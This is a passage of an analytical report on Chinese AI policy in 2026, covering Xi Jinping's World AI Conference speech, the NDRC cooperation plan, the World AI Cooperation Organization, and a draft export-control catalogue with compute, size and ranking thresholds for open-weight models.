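AI models are not on the list of fields that qualify for unconventional measures. The plan covers AI in the next section of chapter 8, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, and its first AI task is to develop high-performance AI chips. Unlike Chinese models, Chinese chips do not yet compete with the best in the world. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report that practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones.

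Financial incentives also favor hardware. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, writes in the DigiChina collection that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when government agencies compare bids. Some data centers that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay up to 50% less for electricity. Sun says Z.ai adapted its GLM models to Chinese chips before the Plan was final because large public contracts effectively require it. He describes no comparable reward for publishing a model's weights.

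The government may still care about open source despite the Plan's weak wording, since it has no need to promise extraordinary measures for something companies already do at their own expense. Some open-source projects may also benefit from the push for "basic software", which would normally include operating systems such as openEuler. But the aim of that push is to replace foreign products, as it was when the industry ministry began to build open-source institutions in 2020. An official who had to choose between a chip program and an open model would find clear instructions in the Plan to protect the chip program.

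### A subdued Plan

In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary in the Chinese financial magazine Caixin, Chen (2026) calls the Plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Chen contrasts this tone with the success of Chinese developers, who had made seven of the world's 28 most capable language models as of March 10, according to an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Other readers had the opposite impression. Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous Plan, and noticed military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society believes AI has gone from one priority among many to the organizing idea of a broad industrial transformation.

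The disagreement is partly about which kind of AI the Plan promotes. The planners are enthusiastic about AI in factories, clinics, farms and government offices, but much more reserved about the most advanced systems. They promise only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, and they want researchers to explore possible routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Costigan points out that the Chinese term means "general-purpose" AI and lacks the American emphasis on human-like intelligence. The Government Work Report, which covers a single year, does not mention AGI. Costigan infers that Beijing considers AGI a worthwhile long-term goal but not an urgent one. In the scenario AI 2027, China's leader commits fully to the AGI race within a few months of this Plan. The Plan's public text contains no such commitment.

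The Plan is more specific about regulation. Chapter 14 calls for stronger algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment, and for managing AI risks over a system's full life cycle. The government will also explore rules that divide legal responsibility among developers, operators and users, a question that the Global AI Governance Action Plan had left open.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, points out that the Plan recommends "trigger-based regulation" for new industries, in which regulators let companies experiment and step in quickly once a concrete danger appears. She says China has taken a similarly tolerant approach to generative AI. This works reasonably well for a chatbot, which its operator can change or shut down. But nobody can recall open weights, so regulators who wait for a danger to appear can restrict only later models.

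### Xi's speech of July 17, 2026

Shanghai has held the World AI Conference since 2018. Xi sent a letter to the first one and attended for the first time in 2026 (Thome, 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes that his 2026 speech was unusual because its full text was public. Xi had previously made most of his remarks about AI in closed Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries of those.

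In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) set out four points on what "all countries" should do. In the first, on openness and economic growth, he said that "we" should seize a historic opportunity to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He did not mention open source again, and that sentence does not refer to models, weights or Chinese companies.

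Xi's second point was that countries should "ensure that AI is secure and controllable". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control". He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, much as the legislature's spokesperson had when defending DeepSeek in 2025. The other two points concerned respect for different cultures and a larger role for the United Nations.

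Xi returned to the subject of control at the end of the speech. He quoted an old saying that a wise man "adapts to changes", and said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" because AI is advancing so fast.

### Readings of the open-source line

The official text of Xi's speech doesn't support some press reports that treated it as a firm commitment to release open-source models. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported that Xi had vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing such models, and had urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" they offered. In the official text, the opportunity is the arrival of AI as a new engine of growth, which Xi wanted countries to use to encourage open source, among other things. Later in the speech, he promised developing countries training places, cooperation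 centers and a weather-warning system. A promise to keep publishing Chinese models would have fitted naturally among these, but he did not make one.

Kristy Loke, a research fellow who studies Chinese AI governance, offers a broader version of the same interpretation in the Asia Society collection. Loke sees openness as central to all four of Xi's points, and as a long-term strategy of sharing know-how, infrastructure and resources. In this view, whether companies keep releasing weights is "almost beside the point". This may well describe the leadership's outlook, but China could remain open in this broad sense while keeping its best weights private, so it doesn't help much in predicting what companies will be allowed to publish.

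Sheehan considers the line a restatement of the status quo, since Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance had a very similar one. That suggests China will not close its models immediately. But much of the speech appealed directly to countries that benefit from free models, so Sheehan had expected more or stronger support for open source if the leadership were fully committed to it. He also suspects that Xi used the saying about adapting to change to signal that the policy depends on current circumstances, though he admits he may be reading too much into a quotation.

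Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the line matters more. Some had speculated that Chinese companies would soon have to stop publishing their models, because training costs keep rising and more capable models are more dangerous to release. Schaefer argues in the DigiChina forum that repeating the commitment showed China isn't ready to abandon open source. She still expects tighter regulation, probably through more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Xi did not mention testing before release, and the Plan's promise to strengthen security assessments is better evidence for her forecast than anything in his speech.

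Webster rejects the idea that Xi "doubled down" on open weights, because the demand for control comes immediately after the line on open source. He thinks the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them. This reading fits the text best, since Xi asked for openness and control without saying which takes priority. But it would also fit almost any Chinese policy document of the past decade, so it can't show whether the balance is shifting. Sheehan's comparison with earlier texts is more helpful on that question, because it shows that the endorsement of open source has hardly changed since 2023 while the warning about control has become stronger.

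Sheehan, Schaefer and Webster agree that the speech changed nothing for companies in July. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference for the Asia Society, reports that the heads of Chinese AI laboratories said the government was not pressing them to close their models. They said Alibaba was keeping some models closed for commercial reasons. That month, however, news organizations reported that officials were considering limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

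### What Xi meant by loss of control

Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when Xi spoke of "loss of control" (失控) specifically about AI. Xi had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group says that Xi also gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai speech. Chinese leaders used to leave the subject to the end of a speech or mention it in passing.

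Like "controllable", the phrase is ambiguous, and Sheehan notes that officials have also used it for industrial systems that go wrong. Arcesati finds no clear sign that the leadership shares many AI safety researchers' worry that a system might pursue goals its makers did not intend. *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay in the same week as the speech. Arcesati takes it as a sign that the Party is moving toward a broad definition of human control, which includes preserving people's judgment and power as they come to rely on AI.

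Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks". According to Sheehan, the terms became prominent with an official AI safety framework in 2025. In that framework, inherent risks include poor training data and flaws in models and algorithms. Secondary risks are the effects on society when people misuse the technology. Arcesati sees the distinction as a hint that Xi may be concerned about how models are designed as well as how people use them.

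Observers at the conference disagreed about how far this concern has spread. Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and reported a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me". Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that in practice "safety" still means security and control of information. He found that laboratories mostly treat safety as obeying the rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Both accounts could be true if Xi's statements on safety go further than the laboratories' work.

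Lu argues that safety seemed a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that the models are close to the frontier, officials have more reason to worry about what the models can do and to show foreigners that they take the danger seriously. Either motive could lead them to restrict open weights, though Xi did not connect loss of control with open release.

### The NDRC's cooperation plan

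The NDRC, the state planning agency, published an Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development on the day of Xi's speech. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) reports that the NDRC issued it jointly with other government departments. Its eight parts cover subjects such as data, computing power, training and ethics. The third part is about sharing the open-source ecosystem.

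This part is three sentences long in the full Chinese text, which Yicai published. The agencies first encourage countries to build international open-source AI communities together, and they also promote the sharing of "general-purpose large models", basic algorithms and software tools. They then propose joint work on a compliance system and on guidelines for 安全 (safety or security). Lastly, they support countries that want to develop their own AI from open-source models.

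The NDRC plan, which mentions models twice, is clearer than the 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose official English version never mentioned them in its section on open source. A country that adapts a Chinese model to its own language and laws would usually want the weights. Foreign readers could easily miss the change, because China Daily's short English summary, *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), covers the communities and the ecosystem but not the sharing of large models.

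The agencies also dropped the earlier document's limit to "non-sensitive" technology. They want a "secure and orderly" ecosystem, which leaves room for restrictions they don't specify. Like Xi in his speech, they use the verbs "encourage", "promote" and "support". The section on open source sets no budget or deadline, names no responsible agency, and doesn't specify which models Chinese companies should share.

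The NDRC also coordinates the AI+ initiative at home, so it is better placed to follow up than a body that only drafts diplomatic texts. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) says the plan is meant to advance Xi's idea of AI as an "international public good". Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably" the to-do list of a new international organization, though the plan does not name the organization.

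### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and the Five-Year Plan adopted it as a goal. WAICO is meant to help poorer countries with skills, computing power and data. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, the day before Xi spoke. According to Graylin and colleagues, the founders reportedly include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Cuba, but no major Western democracy.

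The United Nations, which is working on the same problems, had held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva ten days earlier. Secretary-General António Guterres wants a global fund for AI skills, data and affordable computing. According to Graylin, critics of WAICO see it as a rival institution through which China can set standards and make other countries dependent before the UN agrees on anything binding. Others think it could work alongside the UN fund, since the two have nearly the same aims. Graylin agrees with the critics about China's intentions and with the others about the program's content.

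Thome cautions that little is known about how WAICO will operate. Schaefer points out that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organizations have not been very successful. She finds this offer more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that it is gaining ground.

### What open models do for Chinese diplomacy

Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned against creating "new historical injustice". This message has an obvious appeal for a country without a leading AI company. If its hospitals and ministries rely on a closed American model, a new American restriction could cut them off. A downloaded Chinese model would keep working, though the country would still depend on China for a better one.

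China gains influence and business from its open models. Schaefer describes their popularity as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, from the model down to the hardware. Webster expects people who build on Chinese models to view China more favorably, and perhaps to buy Chinese cloud services. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices while the United States is restricting China's access to chips. Official Chinese texts refer to public goods and don't mention these advantages. The American AI plan of 2025 was more direct about American motives and, as Chorzempa notes, referred to the "geostrategic value" of competitive open models.

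There is some evidence that the offer is attracting users. Graylin reports, without giving figures, that Chinese laboratories earn little from text models at home and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. This revenue comes from customers who pay the laboratories to run models for them, so it doesn't measure how many foreign organizations have downloaded weights for free.

Price and quality make such demand plausible. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which covers models from all countries, found in September that the best open model trailed the leading closed one by three points on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla estimates that open models take a little over four months to match closed ones on long tasks. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but the research group Epoch AI also puts the average gap at about four months. Many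 government offices and small businesses could accept that delay for a lower price.

Xi promised direct help on a much smaller scale than the ambitions he described. China will offer developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years, which Sheehan takes to mean places for 5,000 people. That is 1,000 a year, or fewer than ten a year for each country if China divides them among more than a hundred. Xi also promised AI cooperation centers with six international groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and access for 30 countries to an AI-based weather-warning system.

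Computing power is a harder problem. The NDRC plan includes affordable computing for developing countries, many of which lack the hardware to run the largest open models. But China is also short of advanced chips. According to Graylin, China's leading laboratories still train their best models largely on American hardware accessed through partners abroad. Sending Chinese chips to data centers in Africa or Southeast Asia leaves fewer for companies at home.

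Some governments will also hesitate for political reasons. Webster observes that Chinese developers build a degree of political discipline into the weights, which foreign users who download a model would have to train out. Taiwan is developing a language model from its own government data and minority languages, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models. Costigan doubts that Beijing would support such an effort, despite Xi's call to respect cultural diversity.

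Chinese companies also have competitors in open models. A public consortium in Switzerland has trained a national model and released its weights, data and code, which is more than most Chinese developers publish. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory had returned to releasing open weights by September 2026. In his argument about dependence on Chinese technology, Schaefer assumed that the United States had no cheap open models to offer.

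## Security limits on open release and the 2026 export-control draft

Earlier Chinese policy texts attached security conditions to open source, but used terms such as "non-sensitive" and "secure and controllable" that had no measurable definition. In October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed numerical thresholds. Their draft would put the largest and most capable Chinese models under export licensing, with an easier procedure for companies that release their models openly.

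### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The framework lists risks and suggests countermeasures but is not binding.

In the 2024 version, the committee warned that developers often build products by fine-tuning a foundation model (a large general model meant for adaptation), so a security flaw in the original can pass to everything built on it. In version 2.0, the committee addressed open source more directly, warning that open release helps such flaws spread and makes it easier for criminals to train their own harmful models.

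Testing before release can reduce the number of flaws, but it does much less against criminals, who want a capable model and can train away its refusals. The only sure protection is not to publish dangerously capable models, but the framework doesn't let any agency refuse a release.

The committee also proposed grading AI risks by how people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The State Council had just endorsed grading in its AI+ document without defining the grades. The 2026 draft defines some of them, but in export law, which applies only when technology leaves China.

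### The talks of June and July 2026

*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a July 8 Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, cites three people familiar with the discussions. They said MOFCOM had led meetings over the previous month with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Officials from the NDRC, the state planning agency, also attended. Two of the sources said the proposed limits covered both closed and more open models, including some not yet released.

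One source said officials had also discussed treating leaks and theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who may fund AI startups. The scope of the limits was undecided, and they might apply only to future models. Neither the government bodies nor the companies answered Reuters' questions, so the account depends on anonymous sources. But Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) also reported that month that MOFCOM was consulting AI and chip companies on tighter export controls.

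The sources connected the talks to Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic designed for cybersecurity professionals. Chinese authorities worried that it could find weaknesses in software and that the United States might use it against China. In June, the American government had ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos and its sister model Fable, which gave officials in Beijing a recent example of a government restricting access to a dangerous model.

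A group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a more detailed system in May. According to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, and more advanced technology would go through a security review. Developers could release the most sensitive frontier models only for use in China, or not at all. Publication in the journal gives the proposal some standing but no legal force.

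The government did adopt other restrictions on Chinese AI in the same months. In April, the NDRC ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. New rules on overseas investment took effect on July 1. These measures controlled who could own Chinese AI companies and technology, but did not stop anyone from publishing weights.

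### Announcement No. 48

On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until November 15 to comment. The announcement also requires certain exports of these technologies to be registered, starting the day it was issued and ending when the revised catalogue takes effect.

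The catalogue has one list of prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and another of restricted technologies, which they need permission to export (CSET, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025). Of the 40 new entries, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. *AI 企业出海（三）* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, distinguishes this system from the Export Control Law's separate controls on items with both civilian and military uses. Announcement No. 48 belongs to the catalogue system, which is based on foreign trade law.

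Until the new catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. To register, the company must identify itself and the recipient and give the destination, intended use and expected price. It must also register exports that it had begun but not finished by October 16. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to a MOFCOM spokesperson's published answers.

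The spokesperson called the revision routine, and said it targeted no country and was meant to prevent technology from getting out of control (失控) and spreading improperly. Xi had used the same word about AI in his July speech, where it could refer to machines escaping human control. Here the word also covers solar technology, so it must at least partly mean technology escaping state control. The spokesperson separately mentioned keeping AI under human control, and warned that AI tools for generating malicious code could be turned against critical infrastructure.

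The October text is milder than the July reports suggested.

| Subject | Reported discussion, July 2026 | Announcement No. 48 and MOFCOM's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign use of the best models | Possible limits on access to closed and open models | No limit on access through APIs or apps; licensing when the technology itself leaves China |
| Models already released | Limits might apply only to future models | Technology already public is exempt |
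| Leaks and theft | Possible offences under national security law | Not included |
| Funding of startups | Possible limits on who may invest | No funding rule, but registration when control passes to a foreign owner |
| Making Chinese-designed chips abroad | Ways to prevent it for some companies | Automatic licensing for production abroad |

Officials may have softened their plans after hearing from the companies. Yuyuan Tantian's *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (2026), a post by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, says that the ministries began preparing the draft in the first half of the year. It cites two lawyers who took part in the discussions as saying that the ministries kept adjusting the technical criteria and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The account had reason to present the process as cooperative, but the outcome is consistent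 with the lawyers' description. Alternatively, Reuters' sources may have been describing options that officials never seriously intended to adopt.

### Which models would need a licence

Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, summarizes the annex that lists the technologies. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of these tests:

- **Compute:** training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs.
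- **Size:** the model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- **Ranking:** the model's abilities are among the ten best in the world.

The same compute threshold appeared in an American rule from January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models. That rule did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. The Chinese draft also exempts weights that are already public, but it does cover publishing weights for the first time.

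The ranking test is the most unusual of the three because a model's rank changes whenever a competitor releases something better, while its size and training compute are fixed when training ends. Rankings also differ between tests, and neither Rong's summary nor the spokesperson's answers specify which one counts. The company has to decide whether it needs a licence before it publishes the model, when few outsiders have been able to test it. It might therefore apply for a licence it turns out not to need, or publish without one and have the model enter the top ten a week later.

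A model's training data could also restrict its export. Companies could not export a large model trained on China's "core data", and would need permission to export a model of any size trained on "important data". China's Data Security Law defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a broader category that regulators define for each sector and region. Public web pages would probably fall into neither category, but government records used to train a small medical or mapping model might.

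The draft sets separate thresholds for AI agents. It would restrict agent technology that can, for example, break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with specified accuracy, coordinate at least 60 agents working at once, or choose reliably among at least 200 outside tools. It would move high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work to the prohibited list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also mentions restrictions in the draft on design technology for AI chips that stack or closely combine their parts.

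Two entries on cybersecurity may matter more for future open models than the size threshold. The draft would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. These entries clearly cover specialized hacking tools, but it is less clear whether they would cover a general model that is very good at hacking, such as Mythos. If they did, MOFCOM could treat such a model as a prohibited export, and the easier procedure for open source would not help its developer.

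### A worked example of the compute test

A standard approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Most of the largest models now use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model is active for any one token, so a model can have trillions of parameters but use only tens of billions at a time.

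Take a model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations

This is about an eleventh of the 10^26 threshold. To reach it, the developer would need about 556 billion active parameters with the same number of tokens, or about 333 trillion tokens with the same number of active parameters. Neither change is realistic for a company short of chips.

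But the same model could easily meet the size test, since 50 billion active parameters would be 2.5% of a 2-trillion-parameter total. It could also reach the top ten through better data and methods. Chinese developers that rely on mixture of experts would usually meet the size or ranking test long before the compute test.

The formula covers only the main training run. Developers now use much more compute for later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. If MOFCOM counted that compute, models would reach the threshold sooner. A company could also dispute whether to count experiments, failed runs and the compute used to train a larger model that taught a smaller one.

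### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, the day before Xi spoke in Shanghai. AKE's risk briefing *China* (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that Moonshot called it the largest open-weight model yet built. Independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

K3 exceeds the size threshold by 40%, and meeting one test is enough for the draft to cover it. It also meets the ranking test if MOFCOM accepts those benchmarks. Whether it meets the compute test depends on its active parameters and training tokens, not its total size. With 30 trillion training tokens, K3 would have to use about a fifth of its parameters on every token to reach 10^26 operations. Moonshot's earlier K2 used only about 3%. At that proportion, K3 would have about 90 billion active parameters, and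 its training would take about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, a sixth of the threshold. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of K3's actual training.

K3 would still escape the controls because its weights were public before October. Rong applies the same exemption to other models.

| Model | Parameters | Test it meets | Public weights | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size and ranking | Yes | Exempt |
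| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion | Size | Yes, for the open version | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranking | Yes | Exempt |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | Size | No | Restricted |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 400 billion parameters below the size threshold, so a company that checked only size would miss the restriction imposed by the ranking test. The exemption covers weights that are already public, but not necessarily later versions. If Moonshot trained K3 further and produced a better model, the new weights would not yet be public, and Moonshot would have to check again whether releasing them required a licence.

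### Selling access and handing over weights

MOFCOM mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The spokesperson said the controls do not cover API access, apps, websites or software sold as an online service, because API customers never receive the model itself. The controls also exclude small versions that run on a user's own device, even though some weights leave China in that case.

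The following table applies the spokesperson's answers to a restricted model whose weights are not yet public.

| What the Chinese company does | Is it a controlled export? | Procedure under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No | None |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Yes | Automatic licensing may apply |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Yes | Automatic licensing |
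| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Yes | Ordinary licence |
| Sells the technology to a foreign buyer | Yes | Ordinary licence |

The results are odd if the purpose is to keep weights from spreading. A company could need an ordinary licence to install the model at one German bank, but it could publish the same weights to everyone, including the bank, under the easier procedure. The company can keep control of the file on its own cloud servers abroad, but not after publishing it.

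The lighter treatment of open release makes more sense as industrial policy. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* describes open release as a way for China to compensate for its shortage of computing hardware, because developers around the world improve Chinese models. Private transfers bring fewer of these benefits and can give a foreign competitor exclusive use of Chinese technology. Rong thinks the Manus case helped push the government toward formal controls, and the duty to register a change of ownership fits that explanation. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted by Global Times, also stresses ownership and competition, saying the catalogue can stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.

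MOFCOM also promised extra help for exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. This preference for members is in tension with Yuyuan Tantian's complaint that the United States sorts countries into favored groups. The extra help makes little difference to open weights, which people in every country can download on the same terms.

### Does a first release need a licence?

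The answer is probably yes for a restricted model, but the licence is supposed to be close to automatic.

MOFCOM exempts technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open source or academic papers. An unreleased model does not fit that description. The spokesperson also listed open-sourcing among the kinds of technology export that would qualify for "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures", which implies that publishing weights is an export. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise distinguishes models already released, which the controls don't cover, from future open releases, which can receive automatic licences.

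It shouldn't matter whether the company uploads restricted weights to Hugging Face or to a Chinese site. MOFCOM's test is whether the technology has moved from China to another country, and it has if people abroad can download the weights.

MOFCOM administers the licences. For an ordinary restricted technology, it reviews the effect on trade and the science ministry reviews the technology, and either review can lead to a refusal. Under automatic licensing for Chinese trade in goods, however, MOFCOM has long had to approve any proper application, and it uses the procedure mainly to monitor trade. If automatic licensing means the same here, MOFCOM would have no general right to refuse an open release because it disliked the model.

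The published explanations don't settle whether it does. The spokesperson said companies would "basically" be able to export as soon as they report, which allows for exceptions. "Other facilitation measures" could mean something other than automatic licensing. The spokesperson also did not exclude models trained on important data from the easier procedure, although data laws might still prevent their release.

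Even if automatic licences were nearly guaranteed, MOFCOM could stop a release without a new law. It could find an application incomplete, or decide that the model contained a prohibited technology, such as tools for generating malicious code. It could also revise the catalogue to remove open source from the easier procedure.

Under the temporary registration system, a company supplies information without applying for permission, and Announcement No. 48 contains no grounds for rejecting a registration. The announcement does not mention open release, but licensing technology for use abroad requires registration, and an open-source licence permits such use. The form was evidently designed for ordinary contracts. A company that publishes weights cannot name every recipient or destination, and the expected price is zero.

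### What happened after October 16

Chinese companies kept releasing models. Z.ai, which had attended the summer talks, released the weights of GLM-5.3 for download, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on October 22.

Yuyuan Tantian announced around the same time that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered smoothly and had "completed" open release and overseas licensing. The registration system was then less than a week old. The post doesn't name the models.

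The English accounts make the procedure sound more like an approval. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation in which the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese sentence says the companies finished registering and then finished releasing and licensing their technology, which matches the duty in Announcement No. 48. It doesn't mention the government granting rights. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, so the only account of how registration went comes from a state-linked outlet.

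China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposals on November 2, and the comment period closed on November 15. The ministries had set no date for a final catalogue. According to Yuyuan Tantian, companies mainly wanted clearer instructions on how to apply the rules. A final version could provide them by defining automatic licensing and specifying which rankings count.

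DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 requires separate approval for open release, so open release is not automatic even at the company most closely associated with it. The requirement alone doesn't show that the state now decides what DeepSeek may release, because companies often require internal approval before they publish a product. The approval step would also be a natural time for DeepSeek to check a model against the draft's thresholds.

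### A gate or a legal route

Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is using the draft to make clear that it can stop the release of open models, though it isn't doing so now. In July, Trivium China had already forecast tighter controls on release.

The best argument for this view is that the government would get advance notice. The ranking test targets the most important models, and companies would have to report them before publication. Until October, officials who had not asked a company about its plans might learn of a release when everyone else did. Yuyuan Tantian says the temporary system is meant to give regulators advance notice of what companies want to export, and the wider system would let them identify and cut off transfers that might endanger national security. Once officials know a release is coming,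 they can stop it with a telephone call, regardless of the rules on automatic licensing.

The draft can also be read as a legal route for open release to continue. Without the easier procedure, adding the best models to the catalogue would have required an ordinary licence for every new release. MOFCOM instead named open source among the activities it wanted to help, and exempted everything already public. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters story, notes that the exclusion of APIs and apps could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. A registration record and a licence also help protect a company from accusations of leaking a national asset, which would have been a worry after the summer talks.

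Yuyuan Tantian also defends open weights on safety grounds, arguing that testing a model costs far less than training one, so many more researchers and governments can afford to do it. This argument, like Fu Hongyu's case for outside inspection, is stronger for ordinary defects than for dangerous abilities.

The two readings are compatible, since officials can use the same procedure to approve models this year and hold one back next year. For now, though, the text and the early cases more strongly support reading the procedure as a legal route to open release. Webster observed in August that people had been predicting a forced closure since R1 appeared, yet open releases had continued. They also continued after the October draft. A refusal or a long unexplained delay for a model that met every published condition would be much better evidence that the state was blocking open release than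 the existence of a licensing form.

Such a delay could be hard to recognize. A company doesn't have to explain why it keeps a model private, and it may be doing so to sell access. MOFCOM has not promised to publish refusals. Outsiders might notice only that a company known for open releases had offered its newest model through an API and never released the weights.

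## Evidence for and against a secret, state-run frontier program

Outsiders cannot tell whether a model was withheld because the government blocked its release or because the company made a commercial decision, so they are unlikely to see a secret program directly. But the program in AI 2027 is so large that parts of it should be visible. Two of the five claims drawn from the scenario concern mid-2026 and can already be compared with events: that China's leader has committed to the race for AGI, and that one project has almost half of the country's AI compute. The other three concern dates between the end of December 2026 and February 2027.

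### What Xi told the Politburo

On April 25, 2025, three weeks after AI 2027 came out, Xi chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders hear a lecture from an expert, and Xi then gives his own view. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave this lecture. State media published only a summary, available in English as CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

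Xi told the meeting that China must use the advantages of the new whole-of-nation system (新型举国体制) and become self-reliant in AI. English readers can easily miss the term, which CSET translates as "new structure for leveraging national capabilities".

The original whole-of-nation system, in which the state commanded the scientists, factories and money, produced China's nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The new version leaves more to companies. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Kristy Loke describes it as strong government support combined with an acceptance that the market, not the government, delivers the breakthroughs. Xi asked for an innovation system "led by enterprises" in the same speech. Ben Murphy of CSET notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the 15th Five-Year Plan continues in this direction, giving leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes, partners and spending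 on state-funded projects.

The leadership could still use the phrase to justify a single national laboratory. But in April 2025, Xi called for concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, not AI models.

Xi did not mention open source in the speech, at least in the published summary, although R1 had made DeepSeek famous only three months earlier. The "open sharing" he asked for concerned data. An anonymous ChinaTalk contributor noticed the omission and suggested that Xi may have been alluding to foreigners building on R1 when he called AI an international public good. Still, Xi's main statement on AI that spring emphasized mobilization and left out open source, whereas the Global AI Governance Action Plan promoted open source to foreign governments three months later. It would be inconsistent to treat the diplomatic texts as evidence against a national project without also treating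 this speech as evidence for one.

### General AI or wide use

The specialists in the DigiChina forum drew different conclusions from the same summary. Loke thought China believed it could win its competition with the United States through adoption, and pointed out that the government had improved general access to data and computing power instead of picking AGI champions. Paul Triolo thought the leadership saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and concluded that it was "game on for AI supremacy." Helen Toner of CSET was struck that the summary does not mention large language models, reasoning models or AGI. Zheng works in an older branch of the field.

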